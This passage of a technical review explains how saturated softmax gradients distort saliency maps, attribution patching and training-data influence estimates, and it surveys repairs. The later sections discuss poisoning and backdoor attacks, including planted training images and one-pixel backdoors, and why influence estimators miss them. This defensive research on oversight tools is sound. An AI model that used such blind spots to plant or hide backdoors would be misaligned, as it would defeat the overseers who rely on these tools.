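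The softmax factor p(1 − p), which makes a plain gradient tiny when the model is confident, can make an integrated map cleaner. Miglani and colleagues integrated the gradient of a logit, which doesn't carry this factor. If they had integrated the gradient of the probability, the factor would have shrunk the gradients wherever the model is confident, and the noisy plateau would have counted for less. They note that this works only if the plateau sits at a probability near one; a plateau at 0.6 keeps most of its noise.

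### Giving the flat stretch less weight

The simplest repair is to stop at the split point and discard the rest of the path, which Miglani and colleagues also tested. To measure faithfulness, they blackened the pixels of each image twice, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, and took the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means the ranking better separates important pixels from unimportant ones. As the table shows, stopping early improved this measure by 11 to 17%. It also made the maps somewhat less sensitive to small changes in the image.

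A fixed cut-off is crude, since it may discard parts of the path that matter and keep parts that are flat. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) instead multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output along the path at that point, so gradients from the steepest stretch get the most weight and those from a perfectly flat stretch have zero weight. The method, IDG, also takes more of its samples where the output is changing. In one example, it placed 31 of its 50 samples in the first fifth of the path.

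Walker and colleagues compared several methods on 5,000 ImageNet images. Their insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, while their deletion test blackens the highest-scoring pixels first. Both track the probability of the label. These are the results for one of their three networks, ResNet101:

| Method | Change from integrated gradients | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
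|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | None | 0.498 | 0.181 |
| Left-IG | Stops after 90% of the change in output | 0.535 | 0.148 |
| Guided IG | Follows a different path | 0.547 | 0.155 |
| IDG | Weights gradients by the output's slope | 0.592 | 0.108 |

Part of IDG's advantage came from where it sampled. In a separate comparison on ResNet101, plain integrated gradients improved from 0.167 to 0.146 on deletion when it used IDG's sampling scheme. IDG with evenly spaced samples scored 0.135, and the full method scored 0.110.

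The weighting can break completeness, which Walker and colleagues do not acknowledge. They state that IDG keeps completeness as long as the output never falls along the path. The output never falls in the ReLU example, but IDG gives x a score of 2 when the output changed by only 1. In general, IDG's scores sum to the integral of the squared slope. Losing completeness doesn't matter for ranking pixels, but it does matter to anyone who wants to say that a feature accounts for 40% of a decision.

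*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, November 2026) introduces a method that reduces the weight of the flat stretch and keeps completeness. The method divides the change in output at each step along the path among the pixels. Each pixel's share comes from a softmax over the squared gradients, so the shares sum to one. A step that barely changes the output therefore adds almost nothing to any pixel's attribution, even if its gradients are large.

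The method, ERIG, beat plain integrated gradients in 17 of 18 comparisons, which covered six ImageNet networks, including three vision transformers, with two insertion-type tests and one deletion test. On one of the transformers, the insertion score rose from 0.535 to 0.693. However, an older method that also divides up each step's change in output, in proportion to the squared gradients, did about equally well. Across all the tests, ERIG's average lead over the best competing method was only 0.44%. The two methods' similar results suggest that most of the benefit comes from weighting each step by how much the output changed, and that the exact formula matters less.

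Myana and colleagues emphasize a different result, that ERIG's maps were on average about 47 times as stable under small changes to the image as those of the next-best method. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because noise in the maps falls steadily as the temperature rises, a setting that controls how evenly ERIG spreads credit over the pixels. At a very high temperature, every pixel gets nearly the same score, so the map is extremely stable but doesn't show which pixels mattered. Myana and colleagues caution that low noise and stability do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

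### Taking a different path

Other repairs try to avoid the noisy region. Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, also starts from the baseline, but at each step it changes only the 10% of unfinished pixels that currently have the smallest gradients. It leaves pixels with large gradients for later, which keeps the path away from places where irrelevant pixels strongly affect the output. The method still satisfies completeness because the path's endpoints are the same. It is slower, though, because each step depends on the one before, so the computer can't process the whole path at once.

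The evidence for Guided IG is mixed. It beat plain integrated gradients in all twelve of Walker and colleagues' comparisons, but Myana and colleagues found that plain integrated gradients did better on two of their three tests, for all six networks. Both groups tested a ResNet101 with a black baseline and used a measure that restores pixels and tracks accuracy. Walker and colleagues scored Guided IG at 0.626 and integrated gradients at 0.571, while Myana and colleagues scored them at 0.550 and 0.684. The two groups took their trained networks from different software libraries and used different numbers of steps for integrated gradients (50 and 200). If choices like these can reverse a ranking, small differences in scores deserve little weight.

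*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a path that introduces broad shapes first and fine detail later. The reasoning is that a straight path adds faint fine detail from the start, which can cause erratic gradients before the image has any recognizable structure.

Zhuo and Ge's method, IG², changes both the path and the baseline where it starts. It takes a reference image from another class and alters the original image step by step, so that the network's internal representation of it moves towards that of the reference. The final altered image becomes the baseline. Because each step follows the steepest direction towards the other class, the path leaves the plateau quickly.

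On ImageNet, IG² scored 0.805 against ground-truth annotations, compared with 0.599 for Guided IG, 0.536 for integrated gradients and 0.482 for the plain gradient. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the plain gradient came second at 0.748, behind IG² at 0.795 but ahead of integrated gradients at 0.705 and Guided IG at 0.653. Saturation evidently does not spoil the plain gradient in every task, and a more elaborate path can score worse than a simpler one.

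### The black camera

All these methods still need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can hide a feature as completely as a flat gradient can. The formula for integrated gradients includes the factor x_i − x′_i, the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so if the baseline is black, every black pixel gets a score of zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a black camera. The camera's dark body almost certainly helps the network recognize it, but its black pixels score zero.

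White or grey baselines have the same problem with white or grey pixels. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) proposes expected gradients, which averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training images, so no single colour is automatically unimportant. In Zhuo and Ge's ImageNet test, this raised the score from 0.536 to 0.666. They object that a randomly drawn photograph is unrelated to the image under study, so the comparison picks up irrelevant differences.

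A bad baseline can also bring the original problem back. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) points out that if the whole path lies in a flat region, every gradient along it is zero and so is every score. The zero scores are technically correct, because the input and the baseline produce the same output and there is no difference to explain. But someone who sees only the blank map could easily conclude that the features don't matter, when a different baseline would have shown that they do.

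*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a setting that carries assumptions about what it means for a feature to be missing. Zhuo and Ge wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on the best baseline. Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines with ERIG and found that constant colours gave results similar to black, while other kinds differed more. Sarpong and Commey add that a straight path from a black image starts far from normal photographs, where training has done little to shape the gradients. They recommend reporting the baseline and path with any published map.

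An overseer can sometimes choose the baseline to match the question. If the question is why a network labeled a photograph a camera rather than binoculars, a picture of binoculars is a more sensible baseline than a black image. Removal tests cannot determine which baseline is best in general, because they also have to replace the removed pixels with something, and changing the replacement can change which method scores best.

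## Attribution patching: components hidden by saturated attention

A saliency map shows which parts of an input mattered, but an overseer may also need to know which parts of the network did. To test this with activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, replaces one internal activation with its value on a contrasting prompt, lets the later layers recompute, and records how much the output changes. For example, the clean prompt might ask which country Barcelona is in, and the contrasting prompt might ask the same about Beijing. If replacing one component's activation makes "Spain" much less likely, that component helped to produce the answer.

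Each replacement requires another run of the model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing them all would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for this purpose, replaces those runs with a gradient:

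estimated effect = (contrasting activation − clean activation) · gradient at the clean activation

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. A forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives the gradients, so three passes produce an estimate for every component in the model.

Researchers often use these estimates to rank components, then run actual activation patching on only the highest-ranked ones. Patching exposes overestimates. But if the gradient makes an important component look unimportant, that component ranks low and nobody tests it.

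### How a saturated softmax hides a key

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by a constant, gives a score for that pair. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values.

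If a patch changes only one key, the other tokens' scores stay fixed. The weight on the patched token is then a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s measures its score relative to all the others combined. Suppose the patch moves s from 5 to −5. The weight falls by 0.987, from 0.993 to 0.007. But the sigmoid's slope at 5 is only 0.0066, so the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.066, about fifteen times too small. If the rest of the network responds roughly linearly, the estimated effect of the key is too small by the same factor.

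The head's softmax shrinks the key's estimate this much even if the model's final answer is split evenly between two next words.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes logits instead of probabilities, partly to avoid the final softmax's vanishing gradient, but this would not remove the factor of 0.0066 inside the attention head.

On a single prediction, the output softmax's factor of 1 − p leaves the order of the components unchanged, as it does for pixels. A saturated attention head can change the order, because it shrinks only the estimates for its own queries and keys and for earlier components that act through them. An important key can therefore rank below thousands of trivial components.

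Tokens that receive almost no attention have the same problem in reverse. Under the sigmoid formula, a small weight α reaches one half only after its score rises by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.007, the score must rise by about 5, and the slope at the start is a poor guide to the final weight.

### Missed queries and keys in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such misses in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the largest model, they patched the queries, keys, values and head outputs for the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. They then compared how these components ranked by true effect with how they ranked by attribution patching.

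Attribution patching ranked many important components far too low, especially queries and keys. In many of these cases, patching the query or key substantially changed an attention weight, as we would expect if saturation caused the errors.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing the softmax exactly. They insert the patched query or key, calculate the new attention weights, and multiply the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the worked example, the true fall of 0.987 replaces the predicted 0.066. Only the part of the network after the attention weights is still approximated linearly.

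This could take a lot of compute for keys, because each key can affect the weights at every later position. But changing one key leaves the other tokens' weights in the same proportions to each other, so a single scaling factor gives all the new weights. This way, repairing every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

On the Barcelona prompt, the repair accounted for most of the reduction in misses. Because the repair isn't applied to the output softmax, this is good evidence that the final answer's confidence didn't cause those misses. The output softmax may well have been saturated too, since the researchers chose cities whose country even the smallest model predicted well and measured effects by log-probability, but the repair still recovered the missing components. Their full method, which adds a second repair for cancellation, also gave similar results with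 other output measures.

According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), Edin and colleagues regard easily saturated attention as a major reason why gradient-based attribution fails in language models. Their method, GIM, softens the attention softmax instead of recomputing it. The forward pass uses the normal weights, while the backward pass uses the slopes of a softmax whose scores are divided by a temperature, such as 2. In the worked example, a temperature of 2 would raise the predicted fall from 0.066 to 0.35, which is still only about a third of the true fall. GIM's advantage over the exact repair is that the larger gradient also flows back to earlier components, whose estimates the exact repair does not change.

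### Checking for what remains hidden

Neither method is guaranteed to find every important component, so Kramár and colleagues developed a check that patches random subsets of the components outside the top of the ranking. For each component, they compare the average effect of patching subsets that contain it with the average effect of patching subsets that don't. If the components' effects roughly add up, the difference estimates that component's own effect.

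A statistical test then uses these differences to set an upper limit on the effect that any component outside the top of the ranking could still have, for example any outside the top 1,024, with 99% confidence. In one experiment, the limit fell fairly quickly to the effect of the largest component that the ranking had missed. In another, where the ranking had missed no large component, the limit kept falling as the number of sampled subsets grew.

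This check doesn't use gradients, so a flat softmax can't distort its results. It does assume that effects add up and, like activation patching itself, it shows only a small effect if later components compensate for the patched one.

### Effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues also found components that attribution patching missed because their direct effects on the output nearly cancelled their indirect effects through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a true total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Both gradients are large here, so flatness doesn't cause the error.

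Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and recomputes the estimate. If most of the indirect effect passes through the blocked layer, the cancellation disappears and the estimate rises to nearly 10. GradDrop averages the absolute values of the estimates over all layers, so one large value is enough to raise the component's ranking. The method needs a backward pass for each layer, though reusing intermediate results roughly halves the computation.

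On the Barcelona prompt, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, a clear sign that direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so this cancellation could not have happened there. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

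### When the gradient overstates an effect

The gradient can also overestimate a patch's effect. Suppose a head's attention starts evenly divided, with s = 0, and a patch raises s to 5. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the predicted rise in the attention weight is 1.25, but the actual rise is 0.49. Attribution patching therefore tends to overestimate the effects of heads whose attention is evenly divided and underestimate the effects of heads whose attention is saturated.

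In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) concluded that attribution patching made edges look about twice as important as they were in a small model that completes Python documentation. Edges are the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. They based this conclusion on a line fitted to predict the edges' true effects from the estimates, which had a slope of 0.531. The estimates were only weakly correlated with the true effects (R² = 0.27).

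The twofold figure is less solid than it looks. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.52 (the square root of 0.27) and a slope of 0.531, the estimates and the true effects would have almost the same standard deviation. Most of the low slope would then come from poor agreement between the two, with errors in both directions.

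Syed and colleagues found stronger evidence in the edges with the most extreme estimates. As they moved each edge gradually from its clean to its contrasting value, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the edge's full effect.

Edge attribution patching produced useful rankings even though its estimates of size were poor. On two of three tasks, it recovered previously identified circuits (the groups of components that carry out a task) better than a slower method that uses real patches.

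Syed and colleagues also point out a case in which every estimate is exactly zero. Some researchers measure a patch's effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities move from those of the unpatched model. This divergence is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so its gradient at the clean run is zero for every component, however uncertain the model is.

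Attribution patching can even rank components in roughly the wrong order. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that in small language models, up to Pythia-70m, attribution patching's estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects by the end of training. The paper used integrated gradients as the remedy. Late training can sharpen both a model's attention and its final predictions, so this result alone doesn't show whether the attention softmax or the output softmax was responsible.

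### Adding curvature to the estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second-order term to the estimate. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian of the output measure with respect to that activation, the corrected estimate is

gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

They compute the product Hδ without building the full table H, by taking the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiating the result. This requires one more backward pass, which raised the time per prompt on Pythia-410M from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

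Adding curvature would only partly correct the estimate for the saturated key. In the worked example, slope and curvature together predict that the attention weight will fall by 0.39. Adding the third derivative raises the predicted fall to 1.46, although a weight can't fall by more than 1. The series of derivatives is unreliable here because the patch moves the score by 10, and from a starting score of 5 the series is reliable only for moves of up to about 5.9, by the formula Sao derived for the two-option loss.

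For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each one. In the worked example, five steps would predict a fall of 0.994, close to the true 0.987. Slopes alone at the same five points give 0.980, so for a saturated softmax, nearly all the benefit comes from sampling gradients away from the plateau.

The tests of the correction used models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the factual task, the model must supply a known fact. The table lists the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

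| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for a single expansion. Even five steps left most of the error on factual prompts. Integrated gradients along each head's own path should converge to the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Something other than curvature may therefore cause part of the measured error.

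One head in GPT-2, which detects repeated names, had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also treat a second-order term that is large relative to the original estimate as a warning sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of those with errors above 50%, although only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. For GPT-2 on the name task, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all components, with 28% of the computation. On the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours, whereas they estimate that running integrated gradients on each head separately would take 25 GPU-days per task.

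### Which nonlinearity causes the error

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network's later response rather than to the nonlinearity next to the patched component, but their figures for individual neurons on Pythia-410M suggest the opposite. The median error was 35.2% when they patched a neuron's input, before its activation function, and 4.3% when they patched its output, after the activation function. Kramár and colleagues note that the true effect is the same either way, so most of the error seems to come from the activation function itself.

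Zhang and Wang argue against a local explanation partly because a local correction produced errors above 750%. As they define it, that correction uses the activation function's curvature but omits a factor required by the chain rule, the gradient from the neuron's output to the model's output. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against a proper local correction.

The final softmax made a modest difference. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the error was 40.9% when the metric was log-probability and 33.3% when it was the raw logit, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

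They did not measure saturated attention. They patched the outputs of attention heads, which come after the head's softmax, and never patched queries or keys. Saturated heads in later layers could have contributed to the errors, but the experiments don't separate their contribution from other causes. The comparison with the method of Kramár and colleagues also provides little evidence about the attention repair, because the published repair changes only the estimates for queries and keys.

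### Learning the error from a few real patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use real patches to measure and correct errors in the estimates. For one prompt and one layer, they make 256 exact measurements. They use 64 on a sample of components with both small and large estimates, and calculate the sample's median error. They use the other 192 on the components with the largest estimates, then add the median error to every estimate they haven't checked. This correction works when many components' errors have the same sign.

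In tests on neurons, this method, Guided-AP, lowered the average error by 17 to 26% on Gemma-2-9B, 11 to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% on Qwen3-32B, compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates.

On Gemma they also compared it with the curvature corrections, applied to the 256 components with the largest estimates. These are the results for the name task, with error as a percentage of the total true effect:

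| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| Real patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 |
| One-step curvature correction | 1.32% | 18.69 |
| Five-step curvature correction | 1.31% | 169.23 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Real patches for every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

The five-step correction took longer than actually patching every neuron. An approximation can lose its speed advantage when researchers apply it to one component at a time but can run real patches in large batches.

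A second version of Guided-AP learns each attention head's typical error from 50 earlier prompts and uses it to correct the estimate of the head's average effect on new prompts. On factual prompts, this cut the error of these averages by 75 to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but on the name task it raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, where the correction helps, it must be used on about 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saves as much computation as learning it took.

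They did not measure saturation either, and both versions would probably miss a component hidden by saturation. The single-prompt version adds the same amount to every unchecked estimate, so it can't pick out one important component among thousands that look negligible. The version that learns from earlier prompts measures only the top-ranked heads, about 32 per prompt, so it would never measure a head whose estimate is always close to zero. On factual prompts, its measurements covered only 13 to 18% of the heads, and the others kept their original estimates.

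## Influence estimates: planted training images that looked unimportant

An overseer may want to know which training examples led a model to give a certain output, for instance to find data an attacker planted. The direct test is to delete an example, retrain the model and see whether the output changes, but testing every example this way would require retraining once per example. Influence estimators use gradients instead of retraining, and those gradients shrink when the model fits a training example confidently.

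### Influence functions and TracIn

Training minimizes the average loss over n examples, so each example counts for a share of 1/n. If example i counted for slightly more, the minimum of the average loss would shift, and the trained weights would shift with it at a rate of −H⁻¹g_i, where g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the weights and H is the Hessian of the average loss. The shift is larger when the gradient is larger, and when it points in directions where the average loss curves gently.

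Multiplying by g_test, the gradient of the loss on the test input, gives the effect on that input. Deleting example i reduces its share by 1/n, so the estimated rise in the test loss is

influence of i = (1/n) × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

This is the influence function. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) explains that its derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a model that has reached that point. Deep networks generally violate both assumptions, and where the loss is flat, H may have no inverse unless a small constant is added to its diagonal. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) derives influence functions without assuming convexity, as a limit of differentiating through the training process. This gives the formula a stronger justification, but the formula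 still contains g_i.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the training run and needs no Hessian. In the simplest case, each training step uses one example and moves the weights by −η × g_i, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the step lowers the test loss by η × g_test · g_i. TracIn adds up these amounts over all the steps that used example i. A more common version, TracInCP, saves the model at a few checkpoints during training and scores every example at each one:

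TracInCP score of i = sum over checkpoints of η × g_test · g_i

A dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A training example can therefore get a high score because its gradient points the same way as the test gradient, or because its gradient is long.

### Zeros among the frogs and airplanes

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), Hammoudeh and Lowd tested these estimators on a problem with an obvious answer. They took 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes from CIFAR-10 and added 150 images of handwritten zeros, all labelled "airplane". They then trained 30 networks to tell the two classes apart.

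Networks trained on the photographs alone split handwritten digits almost evenly between the frog and airplane classes. Networks trained with the 150 planted images as well classified every test zero as an airplane, so the planted images clearly determined that result.

For each network, the researchers picked a random test image of a zero and ranked the training images by their estimated influence on its classification. They tried influence functions, TracIn, TracInCP and representer points (which use only the network's final layer). None of the four reliably put planted images in its top five. Influence functions ranked photographs of frogs highest, even though the networks had classified the zeros as airplanes.

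Hammoudeh and Lowd summarized each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of images so far that are planted, and recall is the share of all planted images found so far. The area is 1 if every planted image ranks above every photograph, and about 0.015 for a random ranking, since planted images make up 1.5% of the data.

### The low-loss penalty

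The planted images ranked low because the networks fitted them well. The zeros look much like one another and nothing like the photographs, so they are easy to learn. Their median loss was often several orders of magnitude lower than that of many photographs, both during training and at the end.

In a two-class problem, each g_i has a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. If p is 0.9 for a frog photograph and 0.9999 for a planted zero, the factors are 0.1 and 0.0001. With Jacobians of equal size, the photograph's gradient is 1,000 times as long. Even if the zero's gradient pointed in exactly the same direction as the test gradient, the photograph would outrank it as long as the cosine between the photograph's gradient and the test gradient was above 0.001. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty.

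They also prove that a lower loss always means a smaller slope at the output, under these conditions:

- The network has a single output.
- The loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex in that output.
- The loss is either always decreasing or symmetric around zero.

A convex loss that always decreases gets flatter to the right, where the loss is lower. A symmetric convex loss also gets flatter as it falls toward its minimum from either side.

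For two-class cross-entropy, the slope is exactly 1 − exp(−loss), which almost equals the loss when the loss is small. The theorem also covers squared error, which involves no probabilities, so a close fit can cause the penalty even in a model without a softmax.

With more than two classes, the example with the lower loss can occasionally have the longer gradient. An example with p = 0.91 and the rest of the probability on a single rival has a lower loss than one with p = 0.90 and the rest spread evenly over many rivals, but its gradient at the logits is longer, at 0.127 against about 0.10. This happens only when the two values of p are similar, because the gradient's length always lies between 1 − p and √2 × (1 − p).

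The theorem doesn't cover the Jacobian, which could in principle offset a small slope. It didn't in the experiment, where the ratio between the gradient lengths of the planted images and the photographs closely followed their losses.

In one sense, the low scores may have been right. An influence function estimates the effect of deleting a single example, and after deleting one planted zero, the other 149 would almost certainly preserve the classification. Hammoudeh and Lowd also note that similar examples can collectively drive one another's losses down. An overseer looking for an attack wants to know the whole group's effect, which adding up the individual scores only partly captures. Their survey reports earlier work in which such sums tended to underestimate a group's true effect but still ranked groups fairly well.

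### Dividing each gradient by its length

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, renormalization, divides every gradient by its own length so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracInCP, this gives a score they call GAS, for gradient aggregated similarity:

GAS score of i = sum over checkpoints of η × (g_test · g_i) / (‖g_test‖ × ‖g_i‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. On the planted zeros, renormalization improved all four estimators, and the top five images were now consistently zeros. The area under the precision-recall curve rose by up to 25-fold. Since the area can't exceed 1, the estimator that gained the most must have started at 0.04 or less, not far above random. GAS did best overall.

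A second version of the remedy gives clearer evidence about the cause. Hammoudeh and Lowd divided only by the slope of the loss at the output, leaving differences in the Jacobian unchanged. With two classes, this amounts to replacing cross-entropy with the negative log-odds. It raised TracInCP's average area to 0.998, higher than GAS's. Removing the factor that depends on confidence was therefore enough to find nearly all the planted images.

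Confidence was sometimes only part of the problem. In an attack on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, dividing by the gradient's full length worked better. Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute this mainly to large variation in the size of the Jacobian, which arises inside the network.

Gradient lengths can also differ between layers. In two backdoor attacks on an image classifier, the first convolutional layer and the final linear layer held 0.04% of the weights but made up more than half of the test gradient's length. Dividing the whole gradient by one number doesn't change its direction, which those two layers still dominate. So Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried scaling each layer's gradient to unit length separately, which improved renormalized influence functions up to 3.5-fold.

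The remedy also worked on published attacks, which are harder to detect than handwritten zeros. In one, the attacker alters 50 of 25,000 training images, without changing their labels, so that the network misclassifies one chosen photograph. GAS found the altered images with an average area of 0.906, compared with 0.495 for TracInCP and 0.096 for influence functions. Across four attacks, renormalizing influence functions or representer points increased the area by up to 600-fold. That is possible only if the original area was below 0.002, so the gain mostly reflects how badly the original estimator did.

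### Why earlier checkpoints helped

Before renormalization, TracIn and TracInCP did up to ten times as well on the planted zeros as the methods that use only the final model. The TracIn methods include checkpoints from early in training, when the network had not yet fitted the zeros and their gradients were still large. Influence functions and representer points may reflect only the final stage, when the planted images' losses are tiny.

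TracIn still did much worse than TracInCP, because its score depends on when an example came up in training. During the third pass through the data, the planted images' median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude. TracIn assigned far more influence to zeros used early in that pass than to near-identical zeros used later. TracInCP avoids this by scoring every example at the same checkpoints.

The test input's gradient causes a similar distortion. It tends to be longest at the start of training, when the weights are still random, and at checkpoints where the network predicts a different label from its final one. TracInCP therefore gives the most weight to checkpoints from before the network had learned the behaviour in question. Dividing by the test gradient's length at each checkpoint keeps any one checkpoint from dominating the total. An estimator that uses only the final model doesn't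 need this correction, because the length is the same for every training example and doesn't affect the ranking.

Hammoudeh and Lowd ran GAS on the first checkpoint alone, on the final one alone, and on all of them to find out how much information the early checkpoints add. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for one example of each of three attacks.

| Attack | First checkpoint | Final checkpoint | All checkpoints |
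|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel backdoor, cars labelled as dogs | 0.043 | 0.909 | 0.982 |
| Poisoned film reviews, one negative target | 0.283 | 0.886 | 0.998 |
| Poisoned images, birds and dogs | 0.773 | 0.678 | 0.892 |

In the first two attacks, the direction of the final model's gradients was still informative, even though the gradients had shrunk. In the third, the final checkpoint did worse than the first checkpoint, and combining the two did clearly better than either alone. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest that different planted examples line up with the target at different stages of training. If so, rescaling the final gradients can't recover all the information in the earlier checkpoints.

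### Relative influence

Two years earlier, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, had noticed the same problem from the other side. Influence functions kept returning mislabelled or unusual training examples, and often the same ones for very different test inputs. Barshan and colleagues wanted examples that would explain a particular prediction, so they limited how much each one could change the model as a whole. They asked which example would change the test loss most if reweighting it could move the weights only a fixed small distance. The answer is the example with the highest relative influence, ignoring signs:

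relative influence of i = influence of i / ‖H⁻¹g_i‖

The denominator is the distance the weights would move per unit of reweighting. g_i appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the factor 1 − p cancels, as it does in renormalization.

The two methods differ when the loss curves more in some directions than in others. For example, a model with two weights might have curvature 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. If two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the test gradient is (1, 1), their influences are 1 and 100, leaving out the constant 1/n. Renormalization doesn't change these values, because both training gradients have length 1. Relative influence gives both examples a score of 1, because the second has 100 times the influence but also moves the weights 100 times as far.

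Barshan and colleagues compared the two rankings on a CIFAR-10 classifier by finding the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Influence functions returned only 4,869 different images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. Relative influence returned 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.928. Influence functions evidently missed many images that the model fit confidently.

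Relative influence takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate product with the inverse Hessian for every training example. Barshan and colleagues used it on a training set of 26,430 CIFAR-10 images by approximating the Hessian, but such approximations can be inaccurate in deep networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd call relative influence computationally intractable and wrongly state that Barshan and colleagues tested it only on training sets of a few hundred examples. Renormalization avoids these per-example products.

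### What the length of a gradient is good for

A long gradient often reflects a real effect on the model. For each of 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the single most helpful training example, as ranked by each method in turn, and retrained a simple digit classifier. Removing the examples chosen by influence functions moved the weights by 0.039 on average. Removing those chosen by relative influence changed both the weights and the training losses about a tenth as much. Keeping the gradient's length therefore helps to find the examples that most affect the model overall. Barshan and colleagues also note that high-loss examples can be useful for debugging a model.

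To find mislabelled data, Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, scored each training example by its estimated influence on itself. With a plain dot product, this is the squared length of the example's gradient. This score ranked a random mislabelled example above a random correctly labelled one 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the loss. If every gradient had length 1, every example would score 1, and the score could not separate mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones.

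Hammoudeh and Lowd also accept that large gradients have large effects on training. They object only that the usual approximations give too much weight to a gradient's length and too little to its direction.

Renormalization can also magnify numerical errors. When a model is extremely confident, rounding in standard softmax code can make a tiny gradient point the wrong way, even though its direction is well defined in exact arithmetic. Such a short gradient would barely affect an ordinary influence estimate, but renormalization makes it as long as every other gradient. If all its entries round to zero, its direction is lost and renormalization fails because it divides by zero. The rearranged formula of Barron and colleagues avoids the problem. Rounding can't have affected many useful gradients in the planted-zeros experiment, given the area of 0.998.

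### Removing ordinary photographs

Planted data might be a special case, so Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested renormalization on unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained a network on eight of the ten classes, then fine-tuned it to tell the remaining two apart. For a chosen test photograph, they ranked the fine-tuning images by influence, removed a certain percentage of the highest-ranked images and fine-tuned 20 new models on the rest. The better the ranking, the more often the new models should misclassify the photograph. They repeated this 30 times for each of five pairs of classes.

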